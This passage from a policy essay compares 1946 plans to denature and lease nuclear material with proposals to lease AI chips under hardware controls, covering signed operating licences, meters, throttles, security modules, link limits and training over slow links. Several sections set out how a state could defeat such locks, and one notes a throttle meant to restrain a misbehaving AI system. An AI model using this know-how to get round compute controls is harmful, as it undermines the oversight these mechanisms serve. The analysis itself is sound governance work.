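The Department of Energy gave the fullest official answer in an assessment published in 1997, while it was deciding what to do with surplus plutonium from dismantled warheads. The department said that all the usual grades of plutonium can be used in weapons, and that the only mixture that realistically cannot is nearly pure plutonium-238. The text appears in the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Reactor-Grade & Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*.

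According to the assessment, a state or group limited to the technology of the first nuclear weapons could expect a yield of at least one or a few kilotons from reactor-grade plutonium. The department noted that the radius of destruction of a one-kiloton weapon would be about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. States with more experience could make better weapons, and the most advanced could make weapons generally comparable to those in their existing arsenals. At every level of skill, the material would be less convenient to use, because it would expose workers to more radiation and make weapons harder to design and manufacture.

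A weapon with a small fraction of the normal yield would still destroy the middle of a city. An officer planning an air campaign might well consider it ineffective, but its low yield would not reassure a government that feared its neighbour's leased plutonium.

### The case for the dissenters

The dissenting physicists accept that reactor-grade plutonium can explode, but they deny that this means a state would choose to build weapons from it.

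In 2015, Alexander DeVolpi, a retired reactor physicist from Argonne National Laboratory, argued that a material counts as weapon material only if a country can make weapons from it, test them and put them in its arsenal. Military planners want a predictable yield and a warhead they can store. By this standard, he regards heavily irradiated plutonium as already demilitarised, and he calls the process that makes it so "denaturing".

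His best evidence is the behaviour of states. Every country with nuclear weapons is understood to have produced high-quality material for them, often at great expense, although many countries had large quantities of lower-grade plutonium at almost no additional cost. No government has publicly said that it makes warheads from anything less. The Department of Energy also found in its own assessment that every state with plutonium weapons had chosen weapon-grade material. It reported that in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to convert reactor-grade plutonium into weapon-grade. The United States would have had little reason to consider this if the lower grade were nearly as good.

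DeVolpi also doubts the 1962 result. The government has published exact yields for many other tests but only an upper limit for this one, and he infers that the yield was probably disappointing. The Department of Energy said it withheld the exact yield because the figure would be valuable to countries trying to acquire weapons. Officials might hide a low yield to avoid embarrassment or a high one to avoid encouraging imitators, so the secrecy is weak evidence for either.

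Marsh and Stanford (2006) do not dispute that the test produced a nuclear yield, but they consider it a single data point that confirmed what physicists already knew. In their view, the test avoided the problem of heat and did not show that reactor-grade plutonium is acceptable for building an arsenal or that terrorists could use it. They think a country able to develop a modern design would not waste effort on poor material when it could produce better.

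Critics have suspected that the plutonium used in the 1962 test was of better quality than the name "reactor-grade" suggests. It came from Britain, and its exact composition remains secret. American officials now use "reactor-grade" only for plutonium with less than 80% plutonium-239 and call the range from 80% to 93% "fuel-grade", but in 1962 "reactor-grade" could cover both. Jones (2013) remarks in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium* that a test which seemed to settle the issue has instead caused some of the greatest controversy.

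By 2019, Gregory Jones, a policy analyst who has studied the subject since the 1970s, had concluded that the 1962 material was reactor-grade by the modern definition. He also held that a state could make reliable weapons from reactor-grade plutonium, though they would be less destructive than those made from weapon-grade material. In response to the argument from state behaviour, he wrote that Sweden and Pakistan had both considered using reactor-grade plutonium and that India might have some in its arsenal. He concluded that countries should stop separating plutonium from used fuel altogether.

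The argument still matters because it affects whether the United States should resume recycling used nuclear fuel. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Used nuclear fuel recycling* (2026) recommends doing so, partly because past proliferators "overwhelmingly" obtained their material by other means. One of that paper's three authors is designing a commercial recycling facility for the reactor company Oklo, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Recycling Has Reached a Prime Moment*. That interest is relevant, but it does not make the historical claim wrong.

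### What the dissent means for a lease

Governments that could produce weapon-grade plutonium did so, which is good evidence of what states choose when they are free to. It is much weaker evidence of what a state would have done under the 1946 plan, where only the Authority could lawfully have made weapon-grade material. A state that broke the agreement might have had no plant ready to make such material. The denatured plutonium already on its territory might have been its quickest source, and it would have had to choose between an inferior weapon soon and a better one later.

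The dissenters agree with their opponents in practice, and none of them proposes giving separated plutonium to an untrusted government and relying on its isotopic composition to prevent its use in weapons. DeVolpi wants reactor-grade plutonium protected to the same standard as weapon-grade. Marsh and Stanford want safeguards on reactors and international supervision of reprocessing, partly because a state with both reactors and reprocessing could run its reactors specially to produce weapon-grade plutonium.

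Denaturing has a modest role, smaller than the 1946 planners were counting on. It may discourage a state from basing an arsenal on civil plutonium, and it makes the work harder for a state that tries.

### Adding more plutonium-238

Some engineers have tried to make denaturing work with a different denaturant, plutonium-238, which gives off so much heat that it is unusable in a weapon when nearly pure. Researchers in Germany and Japan have proposed fuel cycles that would produce plutonium with a larger share of plutonium-238 than the plutonium in ordinary used fuel, and the German researchers call the result "proliferation-proof".

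The counterargument is that even a larger share of plutonium-238 would not make the material safe. According to the Department of Energy's assessment, weapon makers have well-developed ways of managing the heat from reactor-grade plutonium, and even developing states would not find this a significant hurdle. The IAEA allows a state to request exemption from safeguards on grounds of isotopic composition only when plutonium-238 exceeds 80% of the plutonium, according to the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary. The proposed mixtures contain far less.

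The heat that makes this plutonium difficult for a weapon maker to handle would also make it harder to handle in a fuel factory, where operators would need more cooling and protection. The barrier to weapon use would also gradually weaken in storage, because half of any stock of plutonium-238 decays in about 88 years, while plutonium-239 lasts for many thousands. The proposals may still be useful as an additional obstacle, but calling them "proliferation-proof" repeats the mistake of claiming that an obstacle makes proliferation impossible.

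### How inspectors now sort the materials

The IAEA estimates a fissile material's "conversion time" and avoids calling the material "safe". It defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn the material into the finished metal components of a nuclear explosive, excluding transport and final assembly. An advisory group gave the agency its planning figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines.

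Cochran set out the figures in 2005, together with the agency's goals for how soon its inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in unused compounds or fuel | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
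| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The estimates assume that the violator already has all its secret facilities, that its workers have tested their methods, and that the other parts of the weapon are ready. The agency may accept longer detection times in a country where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear activities. The figures are therefore meant for planning inspections, not for predicting what any particular government would do.

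They nevertheless fit the twelve scientists' estimate of "some months" for a state with separation plants ready to run. The IAEA estimates three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium under similar assumptions. The uranium-238 in reactor fuel delays a state with a ready plant by months, and a state without one by the time needed to build it.

The IAEA does not similarly credit denatured plutonium with a longer conversion time. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) reproduces the agency's classification, which puts all plutonium with less than 80% plutonium-238 in a single direct-use class. Reactor-grade and weapon-grade plutonium therefore have the same conversion times. The estimate depends on the material's chemical and physical state, above all on whether it is still inside highly radioactive used fuel.

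Cochran, a physicist who worked for an environmental group, thought even this system was too optimistic. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the one-month detection goal is longer than the conversion time, so inspectors could meet their goal and still arrive after the components were finished. The estimated conversion times are also too short for diplomatic pressure to work. He added that inspections were less frequent than the goals required because money was limited and member states resisted.

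### What kind of failure was it?

The physics of denaturing was sound for uranium. Uranium-238 prevents ordinary reactor fuel from exploding, and after eighty years a government still has to enrich the fuel to change that. Technology weakened this barrier by making enrichment plants smaller and harder to find. Atoms for Peace had no Authority to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous material, and its officials moved the line for reasons of reactor performance and alliance politics. They lost Hafstad's cap on quantity in the process, the clearest case of a forgotten caveat.

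Plutonium is harder to classify. The 1946 consultants were right that unwanted isotopes would interfere with a weapon, and later advances in design reduced that interference for experienced states. But the Department of Energy's assessment implies that these advances are not the main reason the consultants' assurance failed. If someone with only first-generation technology could expect a yield of a kiloton or more, the claim that no known method would produce an "effective" explosive was already misleading when they published it. They had treated a poor nuclear weapon as hardly a weapon. The scientists' correction two weeks later, that denaturing would not always preclude weapons, was closer to the truth.

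Secrecy then made the correction hard to use. The United States, which knew the most about denatured plutonium, did not reveal the 1962 test until 1977 and still withholds the exact yield, for sensible reasons. Other governments would have had to rely largely on the supplier's word when deciding whether to accept a neighbour's leased plutonium.

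## How could a leased chip be stopped from running without permission?

The usual proposal is to make the chip stop by itself unless its user keeps supplying fresh permission to run, in the form of an operating licence. The authority has to keep renewing this licence after delivery, whereas denaturing happens once, before delivery, and requires no further action from the supplier.

### Licence, meter and throttle

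*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the mechanism into three parts: a licence that sets how much work a chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the count reaches the limit.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how the parts would work together to enforce American export controls, and an international authority could follow the same steps. The authority would write a small file containing one chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance. It would then sign the file with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the file since, but cannot use that key to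 sign a new file. The chip stores the public key in memory that its user cannot alter, so it can check that a licence is genuine without contacting anybody.

When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence and checks the signature. It also checks that the identity number on the licence matches its own, so that one licence can't run many chips, and that the serial number is higher than any it has already accepted, so that a licence can't be reused. If any check fails, the chip reports that it needs a licence and does not compute. If they all pass, it permanently records the serial number, adds the licence's allowance to its meter and runs normally. The meter counts down as the chip works, and at zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. A well-run data centre would have the next one ready, so its users would hardly notice.

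Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, under which Intel sells some processors with functions that stay locked until the customer buys a licence. It is good evidence that a company can administer chip licences, but much weaker evidence that the lock would hold against a government. A customer who cheated Intel would save some money, whereas a state that cheated on a training limit might gain a military advantage.

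### What the meter should count

A meter can count several things, and O'Gara and colleagues note that modern AI chips already track many of them. What the meter counts affects what an authority can promise.

| The meter counts | The count reflects | Drawback for a lease |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How long the permission lasts | Idle hours use up the allowance |
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has been on | Gives only an upper limit on FLOP |
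| Energy | How heavily the chip is working | A more efficient chip does more work for the same energy |
| Arithmetic operations | The size of the computation | Existing counters were meant for debugging |
| Data sent between chips | Work spread over many chips | Misses work inside a single chip |

Petrie prefers to measure a licence in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Every chip can count them, and they track running time closely, which keeps the rules simple. The sample licence in the paper allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at about two billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would use them up in just under six days.

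Cycles are a poor measure of how much AI work the chip has done. A chip capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second can do about 500,000 operations in one cycle, or none. Counting FLOP would match the thresholds in laws and treaty proposals much better. The H100 already has FLOP counters. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to build a meter but also the weakest against an adversary, because the counters are accessible through the chip's firmware and Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering.

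An authority could use more than one meter. To guard against tampering, Petrie recommends that the chip discard the rest of its allowance if the readings disagree.

### Why the licence works offline

Engineers call this scheme "offline licensing" because the chip can check a signature and count its operations without a network connection. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes the licence as being "used up" while the chip performs operations.

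*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop running when an authority stops issuing licences for them. They would work like a dead man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go of the handle. The authority would not need to send a shutdown command, which a state could block by disconnecting its chips.

Offline licensing also suits customers who keep their data centres disconnected for security. The operator could email a list of chip numbers to the authority and carry the signed licences into the building on a storage device. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise describes renewing licences whenever a connection or a physical delivery is available.

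However, the authority cannot cancel a licence once a chip has it. After a breach, the chips would run until they had used up their current allowances and any spare licences the operator had saved. To limit hoarding, the authority could refuse to issue new licences until the chips attested that they had used the old ones.

Shorter licences would help too, but an existing chip may not have room to record many of them. It has to record each used licence in memory that nobody can reset, and Petrie thinks an existing chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. With room for 100 licences over a five-year life, each would have to last about 18 days.

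### Stopping a chip or slowing it down

A chip without a valid licence could slow down instead of shutting off. In a scheme from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, it would run at 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari. That would leave the operator enough computing power to save work and find out what was wrong.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) explores ways to slow a chip by degrees. Ma, Forzani and their Princeton colleagues simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and restricted parts of its memory system while it performed calculations typical of inference. The most effective of their four preferred methods cut performance by about 80% with one-eighth of the normal resources. Restricting the size of a fast on-chip memory mainly slowed the phase in which a model processes a prompt, while adding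 delay to that memory mainly slowed the phase in which it generates an answer. The methods required very little extra circuitry, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, far less than a thousandth of a second.

The Princeton group wanted to restrain a misbehaving AI system, and assumed that nobody could alter the chip's circuits, even with the chip in hand. A leasing authority could not assume that about a state, whose engineers would be trying to remove the throttle. The simulations are still useful for judging how strongly a throttle would act.

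### Firmware on existing chips

The quickest way to introduce licences would be through firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a team could produce a first working version in three months and a sturdier one in six, and could deploy it within a year. This approach would require no new circuits, but the chip would need to reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, block the installation of older versions, and have some memory that its user cannot rewrite. Nvidia's public description of the H100 implies that it has all three features.

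The authority would have to trust the manufacturer a great deal. If the manufacturer signed a version of the firmware without the licence check, every chip that accepted it could run without a licence. A government might pressure the company to do this, or someone might steal its signing key. A programming error could be nearly as damaging. Petrie warns that operators could keep using a flawed version indefinitely on chips that had not yet received the fix.

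The authority would also depend on existing hardware that engineers designed for customers who wanted to protect their own data and had no reason to attack the chips in their own buildings. Petrie accepts that a firmware lock would be vulnerable to physical attack, but thinks that an attack might require expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That argument is fair for smugglers but less reassuring for a state, which can buy the equipment and spend more time on the attack.

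In their comparison of technical controls, Al Ramiah and colleagues also judge that firmware licensing is easy to introduce but has low resistance to tampering. Petrie proposed it as a stopgap and suggested that more secure hardware could later accept the same licences, so the authority would not have to change its procedures.

### A dedicated security module

*Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop a chip from running if it lacked a current licence where the rules required one, or if its firmware was invalid or out of date. It could therefore force an operator to install a firmware fix, which a firmware lock alone cannot do as reliably.

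The authority would still have to trust the company that designed the module and the factory that made it, but it would rely less on the rest of the chip's software. Because it would be relying mostly on the module, the strength of the scheme would depend on how well engineers could protect the module from someone attacking the chip in a laboratory.

CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they want to avoid being caught. In a "minimally adversarial" setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. "Covertly adversarial" attackers will spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught, and "openly adversarial" ones don't care if they are. CNAS suggests first making chips tamper-evident, which could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and working towards chips that resist tampering altogether.

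This distinction matters for a lease because the same state could move from one setting to another. While it remains in the agreement, it might lose all future deliveries over signs of tampering on a few chips. Once it has announced that it is leaving, it no longer has to worry about evidence of tampering. Tamper evidence could therefore help an authority enforce a lease but do almost nothing to protect the chips after the lease has collapsed.

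Later designs put the module and the AI chip in a protective enclosure. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a "guarantee processor" inside the enclosure can examine everything that enters or leaves the chip. It might require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if the operator did not install it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the enclosure should be able to disable the chip permanently if it detects an attack. The proposal favours open-source designs, so that a member state could examine the processor for hidden functions before accepting it.

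Ansari thinks a single enclosed processor would be easier to protect physically than controls scattered over the chip. But it would also be a single point of failure, and nobody has published a measurement of how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor. If the slowdown were noticeable, a member state might be reluctant to lease the chips when its competitors could buy faster ones.

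### Thousands of small locks

In 2025, Petrie proposed another design, intended to remove the single point of failure. The manufacturer would build thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block would control a simple but necessary operation, such as routing data, and would not perform it without a current licence. If even a few blocks stopped working, the chip's results would be wrong. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

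In this design, each block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip is switched on. The block generates a random number, the operator passes it to the authority, and the authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. Old licences therefore can't be reused, and the block needs no permanent record of them. The authority's public key is built into the circuit, and the block holds no secret that an attacker could extract.

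The blocks would take up very little space. Petrie estimates that each would need at most 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Operating the system could be a greater burden. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which is two billion licences a day. Computers can produce signatures at that rate, but every member's data centres would depend on the authority's signing service. After a power cut, every chip would restart with no allowance, so an operator that had also lost its connection would have to wait for licences to arrive by another route.

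The authority would have to trust that the chip followed the published design. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to make sure that no useful path through the chip avoids the blocks, and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. Such checks are difficult, and Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the available methods of verifying how a chip was made in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that none was sufficient alone. The member state would need the same assurance, so that it knew the blocks could not leak its data or shut down chips for which it held valid licences.

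A key built into the circuit cannot be changed after manufacture. If somebody stole the authority's private key, every chip with the matching public key would accept the thief's licences for as long as the chip worked. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, so that one stolen key would affect only some of the chips.

Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A leasing authority would ordinarily have to defend against states attacking the chips openly, which Petrie treats as the "ambitious" case.

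### How ready the designs are

| Design | Change to the chip | Authors' estimate | Feasibility rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | None, if the chip has the necessary security features | Up to one year | Near-term with existing commercial features; research needed to resist a state |
| Security module | A hardened component, possibly with an enclosure | 18 months to four years of development | Requires research and development |
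| Security blocks | Thousands of small circuits, about 0.5% of the chip's area | Years, with no firmer figure | Requires research and development |

The ratings come from Ansari, who uses "requires R&D" for a mechanism that is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Two years after the first estimates, the stronger designs had still not been built.

Ansari cites an estimate that, once developed, controlled chips would need a further four years to become sufficiently widespread. Adding this to the estimate for the security module gives a total of five and a half to eight years, so if a manufacturer started in late 2026, the chips would be widespread enough between 2032 and 2034. Firmware, the weakest lock, could be ready much sooner, which makes it tempting to start leasing with it and promise a better lock later.

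### What a licence can cap

The European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is useful for testing what a licence could do. Suppose a chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of this on average. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the chip would do about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would then take about 9,600 chip-months, such as 9,600 chips for one month or 800 chips for a year.

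An allowance for each chip cannot prevent such a run without making the chips nearly useless. If the authority permits every chip a normal month's work, a state with 10,000 chips can finish the forbidden run in a month without any chip exceeding its allowance. To stop 100,000 chips from reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP together, the authority would have to limit each one to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about three days' work, for as long as a run might last, and no government would want to lease chips on those terms.

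Al Ramiah and colleagues call this problem "task splitting". They suggest limiting the size of clusters or having a central server issue the licences, so that the authority can see what a group of chips is doing together. The licence would have to name a cluster or a declared job, and the authority would need a way to check the declaration. This raises the harder problem of setting limits by type of use.

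They also describe a meter that would follow a computation from chip to chip. When a chip passed on an intermediate result, its secure processor would attach a "receipt" stating how much computing had gone into it. The receipts would add up to the total for the finished model. This suits a cap on training much better than separate allowances do, but it depends on guarantee processors that do not yet exist.

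A simple operating licence is more useful for ending a lease than for policing it. Even then, a state could keep computing until the licences already issued ran out. Petrie's sample licence of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles would let the chip in this example perform about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. A state that broke with the authority soon after receiving fresh licences for 100,000 chips could complete nearly two runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP before the chips stopped. With daily licences, it could complete only about a third of one run. Members that lease more chips therefore need shorter licences.

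The strength of the throttle matters too. The largest cut in inference speed that Ma and Forzani report for any one of their four preferred methods is about 80%, which would leave unlicensed chips at a fifth of full speed. If training slowed as much, a state could do the run in a month with about 48,000 of these chips. If they ran at 1% of full speed, it would need nearly a million.

### What a lease adds to a sale

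A supplier could sell a chip with all these controls, but the buyer could strongly resent needing the supplier's permission to use a chip it owned. Under a lease, the authority would still own the chip, and the expiry of permission would be an ordinary term of the contract. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have already made a narrower case for renting chips. In a commentary for CNAS, they argue that the United States should rent AI chips to China, because selling them outright reduces the American lead for little benefit.

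Legal ownership would support the authority's right to visit, and would also let it forbid resale, treat any physical alteration as damage to its property and demand an account of every chip. CNAS says that on-chip controls would need a way to track who owns the chips, and inspections where necessary. Under a lease, the authority would be the only owner, so it would check the chips' location and condition instead. If inspectors found that 500 chips were missing from a data centre, the authority could stop signing licences for those chips.

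The lease and the operating licence would expire separately. A lease might last three years and a licence one day. A careful authority would never issue a licence that outlasted the lease, so the chips would stop when the lease ended, and the member would have to return them.

Requiring members to return the chips may be the most valuable part of the arrangement. A chip whose licence has expired is still a complete AI chip, disabled only by a lock. If a member state could keep its expired chips, its engineers could spend years trying to break the lock, and a method that worked might unlock a whole warehouse of them. The authority could also take some returned chips apart to look for signs of tampering. It would have to require the return of broken chips too, since a member might otherwise report working chips as broken and keep them.

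An authority can correct faulty firmware remotely, but a mistake in the circuit remains until somebody removes the chip. Replacing chips at the end of each lease would limit the effect of a stolen key or a design error to one lease period. The member would also have a reason to hand back the old chips, because it would receive faster ones. But the authority would have to buy new hardware every few years and bear the old hardware's loss in value, which would raise the price of the lease.

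None of these rights stops a government that has decided to keep the chips. Because the lessor holds title, other governments would have a clear violation to respond to, but whether the chips kept running would depend only on the lock.

An authority could avoid this danger by keeping the chips in its own data centres and renting out computing time, so that customers never have a chip to attack. Cloud companies do this now, and Ansari rates their power to cut off a customer as "currently deployable". However, members would depend on foreign data centres for all their advanced computing and might not trust the authority with their data. The consultants of 1946 faced a similar choice between a complete monopoly, which was safer, and a lease that governments might accept.

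### The chips already sold

An authority that began leasing controlled chips would have no power over the uncontrolled ones that companies and governments already own. The hardware in those chips doesn't require a licence to run, and no lease obliges their owners to return them.

Petrie hoped that a firmware update could extend the controls to some of these chips. A government could order owners to install the update, or the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, and the chips could then attest that they were running the new version. This might work with a commercial cloud company that expects to buy more chips next year. An owner that wanted computing power free of any treaty would decline the update, and its chips would keep working as before.

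*The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that a significant fraction of the world's computing power will lack hardware controls for a substantial period, even if all new chips have them. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a control, the uncontrolled share would fall to a half after ten months and an eighth after thirty.

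The old, uncontrolled chips could still support large training runs even as their share shrank. Frontier companies typically train on more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara and colleagues. At the speed in the earlier example, 100,000 such chips could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about three days, however many controlled chips the rest of the world had. The uncontrolled stock would also keep growing until the controls were ready. At the same rate of doubling, it would be nearly thirty times larger after four years.

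The planners of 1946 had an easier starting point. There was no civil reactor industry, so the Atomic Development Authority could have leased out almost all the civil fissile material from the beginning. A chip authority's future members would already own many unrestricted chips. The authority might offer to exchange them for leased ones, but it would need a reliable count of the old chips to know whether a member had handed them all over.

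## Can a chip serve ordinary uses and still be useless for dangerous training?

A manufacturer could denature a chip in the 1946 sense only if dangerous training needs a property that ordinary use does not. Uranium can be denatured because an explosion needs a larger share of uranium-235 than a power station does. For chips, the usual candidate is the speed of the links between them. A large training run spreads one computation over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, whereas a finished model can run on a few chips and sends out little except its answers.

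### Why large training runs need fast links

In training, each group of chips processes its own share of the data and calculates small changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers. The groups then pool their changes so that they all continue from the same version of the model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that in conventional training this happens several times a second, so slow links between groups leave the chips idle.

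A slow connection can make training a large model impractical and still carry plenty of text. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, one exchange of training updates would take about eight days for a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years. The same connection could send nearly two million tokens a second, because a token, the word or fragment of a word that a model produces at each step, takes roughly four bytes to send.

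Even the best links become too slow for a large enough training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, developers could not efficiently complete a run of more than 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in three months because the chips would spend too much time moving data.

### Limiting the links

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a "fixed set" of chips. The manufacturer would assemble the chips into a pod where they could exchange data at full speed, but would severely limit the pod's connection to anything outside. RAND wanted to prevent "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer" (quoted in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, 2024). A leasing authority could apply the same idea to data-centre chips.

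O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe how to secure the pod. Each chip would connect only to the others in its set, and would shut down if it detected altered firmware or additional chips. They also describe an "adjustable cap", under which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it exchanges data with and accepts only a limited number of them. A regulator could change that number, so a leasing authority could raise it for a member with an approved project.

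*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the version that best suits a lease. In its example, a pod of 128 chips has fast internal links and an external connection just good enough to carry text in and out during inference. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build it with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the hardware but would not have to see anyone's code, which should make the scheme easier for companies and governments to accept.

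In theory, such a pod works well for ordinary uses but is too slow for dangerous training. Its 128 H100 chips have about 10 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 several times over. But if each chip averages 40% of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a pod working alone would need about six years to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The difficulty is keeping the pods from working together. A chip or network switch has information only about its immediate neighbours, so it cannot easily determine the size of the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and giving the keys only to permitted groups. The H100 can already encrypt data exchanged with its host computer, but its direct links to other chips would probably need new circuits. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a breach of a few chips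 might defeat the limit for many others, which would make the limit easier to overcome than a control that an attacker has to defeat on every chip.

Nobody has established how slow the external connection should be. According to Ansari, a proposal that grew out of a US government request for comment would limit it to less than one gigabyte a second. A paper covered in Dark Reading's *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* said only that the best limit "merits further research". As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. The review rates link limits inside the chip as "speculative", its lowest grade, and external limits on cluster size as "near-term".

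### The chips Nvidia weakened for China

The United States has already tried milder versions of this idea in its export controls. The rules of October 2022 restricted sales to China of chips that had both high computing power and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links than the H100. After the government revised the rules a year later, Nvidia produced the H20, which had fast links but much less computing power.

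| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | Links to other chips, gigabytes a second | Memory speed, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 |

The H800 lost more than half its link speed, but its buyers could still train large models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them in less than two months, according to its technical report of December 2024. Its engineers designed the model and the communication software around the slower links. The run used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly a third of the European Union's threshold, and V3 performed about as well as leading models of the time. The H800 had also lost most of its high-precision arithmetic, which affected scientific simulation, a peaceful use, more than AI development.

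This is only a weak test of the pod proposals, because 400 gigabytes a second is still 400 times the suggested external limit. It does show that engineers can work around a modest cut in link speed.

By the time DeepSeek trained V3, American officials had stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced the earlier criteria for advanced chips with a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size.

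The H20, which Nvidia designed to fall below these limits, is closer to a denatured chip than the H800 is. It does arithmetic about 15% as fast as the H100, which makes it a poor chip for training. But how fast a model generates text often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, and the H20's memory is about 20% faster than the H100's. Chinese companies bought large numbers of H20s, mainly for inference.

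Buyers could also train models on the H20 if they had enough of them. At 40% of peak speed, about 65,000 H20s could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a month, compared with about 9,600 H100-class chips. In April 2025 the US government began requiring export licences for the H20 as well, citing the risk that buyers would use it in a Chinese supercomputer, but in July it told Nvidia it would grant the licences. The threshold on chip performance thus multiplied the number of chips a buyer needed, and officials repeatedly changed their minds about where to set it.

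### Training over slow links

Chips need very fast links only if they have to pool their changes after every step. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Epoch AI reports that the sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cut traffic about 500-fold. Developers can reduce traffic further by compressing what they send.

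Companies with excellent links also have a commercial motive to improve the techniques that make a link limit less effective. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026) is mainly about keeping a training run going when hardware fails. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a conventional run that could continue with fewer chips after a failure used 40% of the available time productively, while a run split among 16 independent groups used 86%. Models trained this way performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

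*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment that used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The run used 236 times less bandwidth than conventional distributed training and matched the quality of a model trained in one data centre. The proposed limit of one gigabyte (eight gigabits) a second would have allowed faster connections than these. A larger model would have more data to exchange, but it would also take longer to compute between exchanges.

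Distributed training wastes some computing power. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight lowers performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a centralised one. The public experiments are also small by frontier standards. INTELLECT-1, one of the best-known models trained over the internet, has 10 billion parameters and took 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. During that run, the sites typically computed for 38 minutes and then spent seven minutes exchanging results.

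Epoch AI thinks such projects could technically reach frontier scale but doubts they will do so this decade, mainly because they are short of chips. The largest active network it found had about 300 times less computing power than a frontier data centre, since volunteers and small companies have to assemble their hardware piece by piece. The forecast is less reassuring about a lease, because a state with 100,000 leased chips would already have the hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from large companies that connect several of their own clusters, and a state with many leased pods would be much more like the companies.

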